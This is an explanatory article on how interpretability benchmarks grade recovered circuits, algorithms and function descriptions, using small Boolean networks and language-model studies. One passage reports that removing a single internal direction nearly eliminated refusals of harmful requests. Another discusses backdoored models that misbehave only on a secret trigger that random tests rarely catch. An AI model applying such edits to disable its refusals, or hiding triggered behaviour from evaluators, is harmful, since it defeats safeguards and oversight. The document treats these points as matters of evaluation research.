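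| Smallest group that worked more than 90% of the time | Number of networks |
|---|---|
| 2 units | 10 |
| 3 units | 19 |
| 4 units | 1 |

An answer key that lists two units as carrying the information would therefore be wrong for 20 of the 30 networks, and their accuracy wouldn't reveal the error. The networks might still all use the same algorithm, updating a single odd-or-even value but storing it across different numbers of units. The 90% threshold also makes the differences look sharper than they are. In one network, the count fell from four to three during training because its best group of three units rose just above the threshold, while accuracy was 100% before and after the change.

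Language models vary in a similar way. He and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture on the IOI task. The five models shared a training recipe and differed only in their random starting point. At the 90% threshold, two attention heads were enough to carry the answer in each of the five, while GPT-2 small needed three. At 95%, the five needed two or three. (These heads only have to carry the answer at the last word, so the counts aren't comparable with the 26 heads in the hand-made circuit.)

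### Many explanations of one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether each network has a single correct explanation, even if different networks have different ones. It used networks small enough to check almost exhaustively.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, and searched for explanations using the field's two main strategies. One strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it. They tested every possible circuit in the network by deleting everything outside it and running what was left, and 85 circuits made no mistakes. For each of these, they looked for ways to read every unit as a logic gate, such that the unit's activations for the gate's 0s and 1s did not overlap. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

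If a unit takes four different values on XOR's four inputs, we can put the cut-off between values read as 0 and values read as 1 in three places, and each place turns the unit into a different gate. These choices multiply across the units of a circuit, so the same circuit can be read as many different combinations of gates.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it inside the network. XOR has many formulas, for example:

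```
(x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2)
(x1 AND NOT x2) OR (x2 AND NOT x1)
```

Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas up to three levels deep, but tested only two candidate algorithms in this network, using interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect-scoring ways to match the candidates' variables to parts of the network, including some for each candidate.

Larger networks had more explanations. As hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700 (leaving out networks where the search found nothing). No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten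 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers.

These counts include the same algorithm found in different places, so 159 matches represent far fewer than 159 distinct algorithms. The circuit test is also lenient, because a circuit only has to give the right answers once everything else is removed. The weights fix every step of the network's arithmetic, so the ambiguity comes from describing that arithmetic in simpler terms.

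This is still a problem for a benchmark whose answer key is one of 45,500 readings. If a method returns another reading that satisfies the same criteria, it is hard to justify marking that answer wrong. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, since Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments.

They do not insist that an explanation be unique. If we only want to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. They compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If uniqueness matters, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to justify the parts of the network it leaves out.

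### The designers' reply

Benchmark designers can reply that they don't have to guess, because they can open the network and check whether the intended mechanism is there. On the two three-bit networks this works well. Take 110 as the base input and 011 as the source, and replace the values that are supposed to represent u:

| System | Values taken from the source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | u = 1 | 0 |
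| Network A | a1 = 0, a2 = 1 | 0 |
| Network B | v = 0, w = 1 | 1 |

Network A agrees with Program A on this pair of inputs and on all the others. Network B fails on this pair, so v and w together do not play the role of u. InterpBench includes this kind of check in training, and its strictness loss also covers the parts of the network that the program doesn't use, much as Méloux and colleagues suggest.

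The reply also holds for at least some claims about larger models. He and colleagues audited seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered claims in advance, such as "at most three heads are enough to carry the answer", then tested them on fresh prompts with real interventions. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. But these claims concern how many heads are enough and don't specify an algorithm.

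So the reply mostly resolves the worry about false keys, if designers run the interventions. It doesn't help black-box methods, which still cannot distinguish Network A from Network B. It also assumes that a network passes the test only if it uses the intended mechanism, and whether that holds depends on where the designers are allowed to look for each variable.

### When the map does the work

In a trained network, a variable may not correspond to any particular unit or head. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, which converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers. They choose some of these numbers to represent the variable, replace them with the corresponding numbers from the source input, and convert the result back into activations. The map must be reversible, but the general definition of the test doesn't require it to be simple.

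If the map can be anything, a lookup table can pass as Program A. Suppose a machine reads x1, x2 and x3 and looks up the answer in the eight-row table. It never computes u. Now re-express its input as (x1 XOR x2, x2, x3), which is reversible, and use the first of these numbers as u. With 011 as the source, the swap goes like this:

| Step | Base 111 | Base 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-express the base | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
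| Replace the first number with the source's 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Translate back into x1, x2, x3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Look up the output | 1 | 0 |
| Program A's output with u swapped | 1 | 0 |

The outputs match for every base and every source, so the lookup table gets a perfect score as an implementation of Program A. But the map computes the XOR, and the table only supplies the correct outputs. The same method works on the input of any system that computes this function, including Network B.

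Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. For any algorithm and any neural network that meet five conditions, some alignment map makes them match perfectly on the interventions used in practice. The conditions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so that no information about the input disappears.
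- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Some networks fail these conditions. In the two-unit network from the first section, five of the eight inputs give h1 = h2 = 0, so no map from h1 and h2 can distinguish those five inputs. Sutter and colleagues argue that large models come close to meeting the conditions in practice, and prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second condition.

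A perfect map might exist but be impossible to find, so the study also trained maps of increasing complexity. One experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, on the IOI task. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the two names appear. A complex enough nonlinear map gave a perfect or near-perfect match to the algorithm, even on untrained models with random weights. Two fully trained models that were too small to learn the task could also be aligned with the algorithm, though less accurately. These models don't meet the condition that the network solves the task.

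This is a serious problem for unrestricted maps, but testing on new inputs may catch some maps that perform the computation themselves. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, the learned map failed on the new names. Such a test wouldn't have caught the map for the lookup table, which is correct on the whole domain.

Restricting the map to linear functions also rules out that example, because XOR is not a weighted sum of x1 and x2. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the match under a linear map improved during training roughly as the model learned the task, as it should if the test is sensible. They find this suggestive, but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. There is evidence that some networks store information nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss that information.

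How much this matters depends on the benchmark. InterpBench assigns each variable to whole heads or MLPs before training, so no flexible map could compute the variable itself, and the benchmark's check remains valid. MIB's variable track is more vulnerable to this problem because entrants search for the variable. Its strongest baseline used linear maps, and later entrants improved on it with nonlinear ones. Their higher scores could mean that they found variables the linear maps missed, or that the nonlinear maps computed some of those variables themselves.

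### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Circuits are usually checked for faithfulness. Using pairs of equal-sized circuits, Geng and colleagues compared faithfulness with their behavioural measure of how well a circuit reproduces the full model's answers on new prompts.

They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how close its output probabilities were to the model's, and took the behavioural measure on 100 other prompts. A *misranking* is a pair of circuits in which the one with the better faithfulness score does worse on the behavioural measure.

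Four discovery methods supplied the circuits, for four tasks in ordinarily trained language models. These were the results when they replaced the signals from outside each circuit with signals from other prompts:

| Discovery method | Misranked pairs | Average loss on the behavioural measure in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
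| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |

The percentages are high, but the losses are small. With 100 test prompts, one or two prompts can account for a difference of one or two points, so some of these misrankings are probably noise. When He and colleagues tried many groups of heads on the same 100 prompts and accepted a claim if any group cleared the threshold, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they still did so 16% of the time.

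Noise can't explain the larger failures. Geng and colleagues also edited known circuits at random, keeping their size fixed, and replaced signals from outside the circuit with zeros. In one InterpBench task, the edited circuit then scored better on faithfulness than the known one in 72% of comparisons, although these better-scoring edited circuits were on average 61 points worse on the behavioural measure.

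They propose that replacing outside signals also changes the inputs to the circuit itself. A circuit may score well because it works well on these unusual inputs, even if it describes the model's normal operation less well. To test this, they took 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both sets. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, which makes success easier, but in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

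This argument assumes that the behavioural measure is more reliable, but Geng and colleagues also measure behaviour under intervention. They run the circuit with the signals from outside it taken from other prompts, so the measure meant to detect distortion can be distorted in the same way. They claim only that faithfulness fails to track behaviour, which is different from mechanism.

In all ten InterpBench tasks tested, the circuits found by EAP-IG did at least as well on the behavioural measure, on average, as the known circuit of the same size. In one task they averaged 100%, while the known circuit got 97.8%. Anyone who chose circuits by this measure would often have passed over the one the designers had built in.

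## What does the function determine, and what does it leave open?

A test on outputs can miss the circuit that designers built into a network, but a function's full input-output table still determines several other descriptions. These are canonical, meaning each has exactly one correct version. The table can also determine what information one stage of an implementation must pass to the next. Program A and Program B have the same canonical descriptions, so these can serve as an answer key even when we don't know which program is running.

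### The function as a polynomial

The truth table is a canonical form, though not a very informative one. Another is the *algebraic normal form*, a polynomial in which 1 + 1 = 0, so addition is XOR and multiplication is AND. A bit squared is the same bit, so no variable needs an exponent, and with three inputs there are only eight possible terms.

*Improved Algorithms for Solving Polynomial Systems over GF(2) by Multiple Parity-Counting* (2020) gives the rule for finding the coefficients. For each term, take every input whose 1s all fall on that term's variables, and add up the outputs. With f for the three-bit example:

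| Term | Outputs to add | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f(000) = 0 | 0 |
| x1 | f(000) + f(100) = 0 + 0 | 0 |
| x2 | f(000) + f(010) = 0 + 0 | 0 |
| x3 | f(000) + f(001) = 0 + 0 | 0 |
| x1x2 | f(000) + f(100) + f(010) + f(110) = 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| x1x3 | f(000) + f(100) + f(001) + f(101) = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 | 1 |
| x2x3 | f(000) + f(010) + f(001) + f(011) = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 | 1 |
| x1x2x3 | all eight outputs = 1 + 1 | 0 |

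The polynomial for the three-bit example is therefore x1x3 + x2x3 (mod 2), and no other polynomial of this kind computes the same function. There are 256 such polynomials, because each has eight coefficients that are 0 or 1. There are also 256 possible tables of eight binary outputs. Since every table has at least one polynomial, each must have exactly one.

This polynomial has the same form as Program B, with x1x3 as v, x2x3 as w and the plus sign as the final XOR. But the calculation used only the outputs, so getting this polynomial from a method gives no evidence about whether the system computes v and w.

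### The function as a sum of parities

The *Fourier expansion* uses ordinary arithmetic. Its building blocks are parities: for a set S of inputs, the parity χ_S is +1 if an even number of the inputs in S are 1, and −1 if an odd number are. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) gives the coefficient of each parity for functions with inputs of 0 and 1. With three inputs it is:

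```
coefficient of S = (1/8) * sum over all inputs x of f(x) * χ_S(x)
```

The three-bit example is 1 only at 011 and 101, so only those two rows contribute:

| S | Parity at 011 | Parity at 101 | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| {1} | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| {2} | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| {3} | −1 | −1 | −1/4 |
| {1,2} | −1 | −1 | −1/4 |
| {1,3} | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| {2,3} | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

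The sum of these four terms can be factored:

```
f = 1/4 - (1/4) χ_{1,2} - (1/4) χ_{3} + (1/4) χ_{1,2,3}
  = (1 - χ_{1,2})/2 * (1 - χ_{3})/2
```

The first factor equals x1 XOR x2 and the second equals x3, so this form looks like Program A. The function has two canonical forms that resemble different programs, and neither form is evidence about which program produced the outputs.

O'Donnell (2012) proves in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* that the Fourier expansion is unique, and shows how to read facts about the function from its coefficients. The coefficient of the empty set is the average output, here 1/4 because two of the eight outputs are 1. The coefficients also give each variable's *influence*, the fraction of inputs on which flipping that variable changes the output. All three variables have influence 1/2. A recovery method that reports x3 as more influential than x1 in this sense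 is wrong, however the model computes the function.

A benchmark must specify its conventions before it can grade such an answer. O'Donnell writes outputs as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, which changes the four coefficients to 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2. *Degree is Important* (2025) defines the closely related Walsh–Hadamard transform as a sum rather than an average, which gives 4, 4, 4 and −4.

The choice of form also affects how complicated a function looks. The XOR of 100 inputs has 100 terms as a polynomial mod 2 but only two in the Fourier expansion. The AND of 100 inputs has one term as a polynomial mod 2 but 2^100 in the Fourier expansion. A method biased toward simple functions is therefore biased toward different functions depending on the form it searches in.

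Converting a complete table into its polynomial takes roughly n·2^n steps for n inputs, or about 20 million for 20 inputs. Nobody can fill in the table for functions with many more inputs, but some algorithms can find the large Fourier coefficients by querying the function.

### When the function requires an intermediate value

A function's input-output table can show that any implementation with a certain layout must compute a particular intermediate value, though a canonical form doesn't show which intermediate values an implementation computes. Circuit designers use this when they split a large function into smaller ones that fit on a chip. The standard method goes back to R. L. Ashenhurst and H. A. Curtis. Lee and Ye describe it in *A Relational Approach to Functional Decomposition of Logic Circuits* as merging identical columns of a chart.

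Suppose we want to write the three-bit example as g(h(x1, x2), x3), where h returns a single bit. The chart has a column for each setting of x1 and x2 and a row for each value of x3:

| | x1x2 = 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If h gives the same bit for two settings, g cannot tell them apart, so the output must be the same for both at every value of x3. Their columns must therefore be identical. This chart has only two distinct columns, so one bit is enough. That bit must separate 01 and 10 from 00 and 11, which means that h is x1 XOR x2 or its negation. (Either works, because g can undo the negation.)

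Grouping x1 with x3 gives a different result:

| | x1x3 = 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping x1 with x3 gives three distinct columns, as does grouping x2 with x3. One bit cannot distinguish three columns. Two bits can, but that is no fewer than passing on the two inputs themselves.

So the function requires the XOR only in descriptions of the form g(h(x1, x2), x3), where x1 and x2 affect the output only through a value h that does not depend on x3. Program A has this form. Program B combines x3 with x1 and with x2 separately, then combines the results to get the final output. None of its values depends on x1 and x2 alone, so it has no variable for the XOR.

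Program B is still consistent with the second chart. The rest of the program uses v from the x1–x3 side, and it also uses x3 to compute w. Together, v and x3 take three combinations of values (00, 01 and 11), one for each distinct column.

The requirement also disappears if h can use x3. *Practical Boolean Decomposition for Delay-driven LUT Mapping* (2024) describes a more general decomposition in which h and g can share some inputs. If the output is h(x1, x2, x3) AND x3, then h has to equal x1 XOR x2 only when x3 is 1. It can return anything on the four rows where x3 is 0, so 16 functions work for h.

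Missing rows cause a similar problem. Lee and Ye note that when some outputs are unspecified, the columns may merge in several ways. If nobody has observed the output at 111, the column for x1x2 = 11 could match either of the others. Depending on the merge, h is either x1 XOR x2 or x1 OR x2, as in the seven-row case from the first section.

A test can fairly ask for h if it states the required form, covers the whole domain and accepts the negation. Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, needed a similar allowance when they searched for formulas describing individual hidden units in trained networks. They counted two units as encoding the same concept if a reversible transformation turned one into the other. For a unit that had learned the determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix, the search returned the determinant with its sign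 reversed, and it would be unreasonable to mark that answer wrong.

### Functions on strings

The same idea works for functions on strings of any length, although the chart is then infinite. It leads to a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s about *finite automata*. These machines read a string one symbol at a time and are always in one of a fixed number of states, and their output depends on the state they end in.

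Take the function that returns 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Each column below is the start of a string, and each row is a possible continuation:

| Continuation | Start: empty | Start: 1 | Start: 10 | Start: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

However far we extend the chart, it will have only two distinct columns, one for starts with an even number of 1s and one for starts with an odd number. If two starts have different columns, an automaton must be in different states after them, because from the same state it would give the same output after every continuation. It therefore needs at least one state per distinct column. One per column is enough, because a start's column determines the column we get by adding one more symbol to that start.

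The Myhill–Nerode theorem says that a finite automaton can compute a function exactly when the chart has finitely many distinct columns. The smallest such automaton has one state for each, and it is unique apart from the names of the states. For parity, it is:

```
start in EVEN
on reading 0: stay in the same state
on reading 1: switch between EVEN and ODD
output 1 if the last state is ODD, otherwise 0
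```

This minimal automaton is the same for every machine that computes the function, so it cannot show how a particular machine keeps count. For example, a four-state machine that counts the 1s up to four and then starts again could compute the same function. The minimal automaton also doesn't show where a machine holds the information. The 30 parity networks of He and colleagues needed different numbers of hidden units to carry the odd-or-even value.

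The input–output function does not determine whether a system has loops if the test fixes how long the system runs. The looped network and the one-way chain from the previous section are an example. He and colleagues prove that, for every recurrent network in their setting and any single delay, there is a one-way network with the same input–output behaviour at that delay.

Researchers have extracted automata from trained networks, but programs in a general-purpose language have no computable canonical form of this kind. If an algorithm could convert every program to a canonical form, we could decide whether any two programs compute the same function by comparing their forms. Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can decide this for all programs.

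### Methods that depend only on the function

Canonical forms are properties of a function, and the corresponding property of a method is *implementation invariance*. Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues stated it as an axiom in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), for methods that divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Such a method should give identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) had already described this as an ideal.

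"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" proposes implementation invariance, the axiom that an attribution method should give identical results for networks that compute the same function. The paper argues that credit for an output concerns its relation to the inputs and doesn't involve the implementation. The axiom also has a practical justification, since a method that breaks it could give different explanations of identical behaviour.

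Their appendix gives two small networks that agree for all real inputs:

```
f(x1, x2) = max(0, max(0, x1) - 1 - max(0, x2))
g(x1, x2) = max(0, max(0, x1 - 1) - max(0, x2))
```

At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, the networks f and g both return 1. *Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from a baseline (here (0, 0)) to the actual input. It gives x1 a score of 1.5 and x2 a score of −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backward from layer to layer, gives the same scores for f but 2 and −1 for g, because the two networks compute different intermediate values.

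Whether a method satisfies the axiom depends mostly on what it uses:

- *Outputs only.* *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) points out that black-box methods satisfy the axiom naturally, because they use no details of the implementation. SHAP, which estimates each input's contribution by including and excluding inputs in different combinations, is one example.
- *Gradients with respect to the input.* These require white-box access in practice, but they are properties of the function. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom, and so does SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).
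- *Layer-by-layer contributions.* DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate the axiom.
- *Weights.* *Explaining Explanations* (2020) gives the example of a method that finds interactions between inputs by examining a network's first layer. Two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers, as Networks A and B do.

The guarantee for gradients needs care when the domain contains only 0s and 1s. Network A and the small network with two hidden units from the first section agree on all eight inputs of the three-bit example. On the input 101, with 000 as the baseline, integrated gradients divides the credit like this:

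| Network | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Network with two hidden units | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The scores differ because integrated gradients also uses points between 000 and 101, such as (0.6, 0, 0.6), where Network A returns 0.2 and the other network returns 0. This doesn't contradict the axiom, because the two networks are functionally equivalent on the eight inputs but not on all real inputs. But if a benchmark's domain consists of bits, integrated gradients can respond to differences outside that domain. A method like SHAP gives 1/2, 0 and 1/2 for both networks if it only switches inputs between 0 and 1.

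The method's settings must also be the same for both models. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which extends integrated gradients to inputs that affect one another, proves invariance only when both models are explained with the same assumed causal relations among the inputs. Ordinary integrated gradients requires the same baseline for both models.

The axiom was designed for attribution, but it also makes sense for recovery methods. A recovery method that satisfies it must return the same description for Program A and Program B, so that description should be graded as a description of the function. A method for finding circuits should violate the axiom, because it is meant to report differences that don't appear in the function.

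### What an answer about the function cannot predict

The main objection to grading by function is that two systems with the same outputs can respond differently when someone changes their internals. For example, suppose we delete the first hidden unit of Network A, a1, and the first hidden unit of Network B, v, by setting each to 0. These are the only inputs on which either the original or an edited output is 1:

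| Input | Both networks before the edit | Network A without a1 | Network B without v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Network A now returns 1 on a single input, while Network B computes x2 AND x3. Nobody could have predicted this difference from a description of the original function alone, however accurate.

The same problem arises with language models. Five models studied by He and colleagues refused 65% to 91% of a set of harmful requests. After one direction was removed from each model's residual stream, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 such requests. Adding a direction of this kind made them refuse 94.5% to 99.8% of harmless requests. Nobody could learn from the original refusal rates that the refusals depended so heavily on one direction. The edited model's outputs do show the edit's effect, but choosing the edit required knowing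 something about the internals.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, frame the objection using two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory faithfulness* if its intermediate steps also match the model's. They argue that an explanation without explanatory faithfulness describes what the model does but not how, and that components that work differently may then receive the same explanation.

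The question "why did it do that?" can be about how the output depends on the input or about which steps produced the output. The three-bit example returns 1 on 101, and flipping any of the three bits would change the output to 0. That explanation follows from the function, so it holds for every implementation. The steps that produced the 1 depend on the program. In Program A, u and x3 were both 1, while in Program B, v was 1 and w was 0.

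Gauderis and colleagues also allow more freedom about mechanism than their objection might suggest. They treat a model's input–output behaviour as fixed but its division into parts as variable. They propose rewriting the model into simpler parts, without changing its function, and then explaining those parts. If this turned Program B into Program A, the explanation might be clearer, but it would predict the effects of edits to Program A, not Program B.

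### What a complete domain already includes

A model's function on a complete domain covers every possible input, which addresses the common worry that a model judged by its outputs may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. If a model misbehaves only when a secret trigger appears in its input, the inputs with the trigger are rows of its table, and any description that omits the misbehaviour is wrong on those rows. Barbiero and colleagues set a similarly strict standard. They call a function completely interpretable to a user only if the user's own reasoning, after translation, reaches the function's result on every possible input, and partially interpretable if the two match on only some inputs.

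The reply is correct about behaviour, and it exposes a common confusion between a hidden mechanism and a hidden output. But it holds only if the domain includes every possible input. Suppose a model reads 30 bits and misbehaves on one input. Its full input-output table has about a billion rows, so a million random queries have only about a 0.1% chance of finding the bad one.

Approximate descriptions make rare misbehaviour even harder to see. Flipping one output of a 30-bit function changes every Fourier coefficient by one part in 2^30, so a description that keeps only the large coefficients would probably miss the change. The change may be easier to see in the polynomial. Changing the three-bit example's output at 111 from 0 to 1 adds only the term x1x2x3. But changing its output at 000 adds all eight possible terms, which cancels the two that were already there, so a rare exception can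 be hard to see in this form too.

Even a complete table isn't enough to predict the effects of internal edits or the outputs for inputs outside its domain. For instance, if x1 can be 2, Network A returns 2 on the input (2, 0, 1), while the network with two hidden units returns 0. One can predict this difference from the weights but not from the eight rows alone, even if one calls it a fact about the function on a larger domain.

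White-box access may also help answer questions about a language model's behaviour, because no one can test every prompt. An internal signal that seems connected to a trigger could suggest which inputs to try, and the model's outputs would then show whether the suspicion was right.

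## How should a recovered description be scored against a function?

A grader can score a description against a function only if the description yields outputs. Programs, formulas and tables do this directly, while a description in ordinary English needs a reader to work out what it predicts. The grader can then compare those outputs with the system's on random inputs, on inputs chosen to expose differences, or on the whole domain, or can try to prove that the two always agree. The evidence gets stronger in roughly that order. (Circuit faithfulness is a separate kind of score, because it depends on interventions as well as outputs.)

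Many graders skip all of this and compare the description's text with an answer key.

### Why matching the text fails

Suppose the answer key for the three-bit example is Program A. One method returns Program B, and another returns Program A with OR in place of XOR. A simple text score goes through the ten tokens of Program A and counts how many of them appear in the same position in the returned program:

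| Returned program | Matching tokens | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Program A with OR for XOR | 9 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Program B | 5 of 10 | 8 of 8 |

So the text score puts the wrong program well ahead of the right one.

More sophisticated text scores have the same flaw. BLEU, a common one, counts the short runs of tokens that two texts share. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that programs whose output differed from the reference solution's on some input often had higher BLEU scores than functionally equivalent ones. Some scores also compare the programs' syntax trees and data flow, but *CodeBERTScore* (2023) points out that a correct program can differ from the reference in both, as Program B does.

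In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to read the weights of Tracr-compiled transformers and write out the RASP programs behind them. On 1,000 new programs, 26% of its answers were identical to the original program, but 73% were functionally equivalent to it. Exact matching would have rejected almost two thirds of the correct answers. The choice of score also changed which way of running the network looked better. When they gave the network the correct program so far at each step, instead of its own earlier output, exact matches rose to 30% while functional equivalence fell to 41%.

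Running the code doesn't fully solve the problem if the tests check for details of the intended implementation. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, grades solutions by running tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required specific implementation details and so rejected many correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of a successor benchmark, which estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict in the same way, and others had tests that covered so little that incomplete repairs passed.

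### Agreement on random inputs

Suppose a description is wrong on a share e of all inputs. A random input exposes the error with probability e, so the description passes one test with probability 1 − e. The chance that it passes m independent tests is:

```
(1 - e)^m <= exp(-e*m)
```

This holds because 1 − e is never larger than exp(−e). The chance is below 5% if e·m is at least ln 20, which is about 3. For e = 1%, that means about 300 tests.

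If a description passes 300 random tests, we can rule out an error rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. This means that a description with an error rate that high would pass all 300 at most 5% of the time, not that the description has a 95% chance of being right. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the size of the domain, which makes random testing attractive for large systems.

The calculation assumes that the description was fixed before the tests. If a method tries 1,000 candidates on the same tests and returns one that passes, some bad candidate is much more likely to pass by luck. Multiplying the bound by 1,000 accounts for this but raises the number of tests needed to about 990. It is easier to draw fresh tests after the method has given its answer.

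Descriptions of trained networks are rarely perfect, so graders often report the share of inputs on which the description and the network agree. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from small trained transformers and call a program faithful if it matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. They count an input as a match only if the program and the model make the same top prediction at every position the model was trained on, which is stricter than averaging over positions.

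A percentage like this needs a baseline. A program that always returns 0 matches the three-bit example on six of eight inputs, or 75%. It matches the AND of 20 bits on all but one of about a million inputs.

Random tests are very unlikely to find that one input. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs, so the chance that 10,000 uniform queries include it is:

```
1 - (1 - 1/2^20)^10000 = 0.0095, or just under 1%
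```

A 95% chance of finding the one input where the description is wrong would take about 3.1 million random queries, three times as many as checking every input once. Passing 10,000 tests correctly rules out error rates above about 0.03%, since the true rate is about 0.0001%. But the error rate is the wrong thing to measure if that one input triggers something dangerous.

### Which inputs, and how often

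An error rate also depends on how often each input occurs. The program (x1 OR x2) AND x3 is wrong about the three-bit example only at 111. Here is its error rate when the three bits are independent:

| Chance that each bit is 1 | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 72.9% |

The function and the description are the same in all three rows. A benchmark result of "87.5% correct" is incomplete without the distribution of the test inputs, and passing 300 tests supports a claim only about the distribution they came from.

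In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to, but the copying step fits this description well only for numbers above about 6. When all numbers are equally likely, only about 0.01% of sequences have no number above 6, so the weakness barely affects average accuracy, but it could matter a lot to someone who mostly uses small numbers.

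Scoring also requires care about which inputs are in the domain. In one pair of programs from Thurnherr and Riesen, one program had `abs(x)` where the other had `x if x > 0 else 0`. These expressions differ for every negative number, but the programs were equivalent because x was a count and could never be negative.

### Inputs chosen to expose a difference

A grader who suspects that a method has confused OR with XOR can test 111 directly instead of waiting for it to come up at random. *Differential testing* automates the search for inputs on which two programs give different outputs.

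*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) used two differential testing tools to grade programs that language models had written from examples. The targets were 1,114 hidden Python functions, each presented both with and without its original name. The strongest model tested, o3-mini, began with ten input–output examples per function. Its first program fitted all ten in 67.6% of cases but passed the differential tests in only 38.9%. More than four in ten of the programs that fitted the examples were therefore wrong. This isn't very surprising, since even ten random tests would rule out only error rates of about 30% or more.

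The choice of tests can matter more than their number. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added tests to a coding benchmark by generating inputs with language models and automatically mutating existing ones. The expanded benchmark caught a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original tests. A reduced set with 47 times fewer tests was about as effective.

If an input is in the function's domain, a single counterexample on it proves that a description is wrong. In one case from CodeARC, the hidden function raised an error on a list containing items of a type it could not process, but the model's program didn't. This mismatch should count against the program only if such lists were supposed to be inputs.

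Failing to find a counterexample proves much less than finding one, because the result depends on how good the search was. Wei and colleagues note that no perfect testing tool can exist for programs in general, since program equivalence is undecidable. The share of chosen inputs on which a description fails isn't an estimate of its error rate, because the tester picked inputs likely to expose errors. It makes sense to report results for random and chosen inputs separately.

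### Every input, and proof

Checking every input to a 20-bit function takes about a million runs, which is easy for a small system, but a 60-bit function takes about 10^18. With only black-box access, being certain that a description is correct requires checking every input, because the system could differ from the description on any input that hasn't been tested.

A grader who can read the system's code or weights may be able to prove agreement without running every input. For two Boolean circuits, the usual approach is to XOR their outputs and check whether the result can ever be 1. For Program A and its OR variant, the XOR simplifies to x1 AND x2 AND x3, which is 1 at 111, so the programs differ there. For Programs A and B, the XOR is always 0, so they agree on every input.

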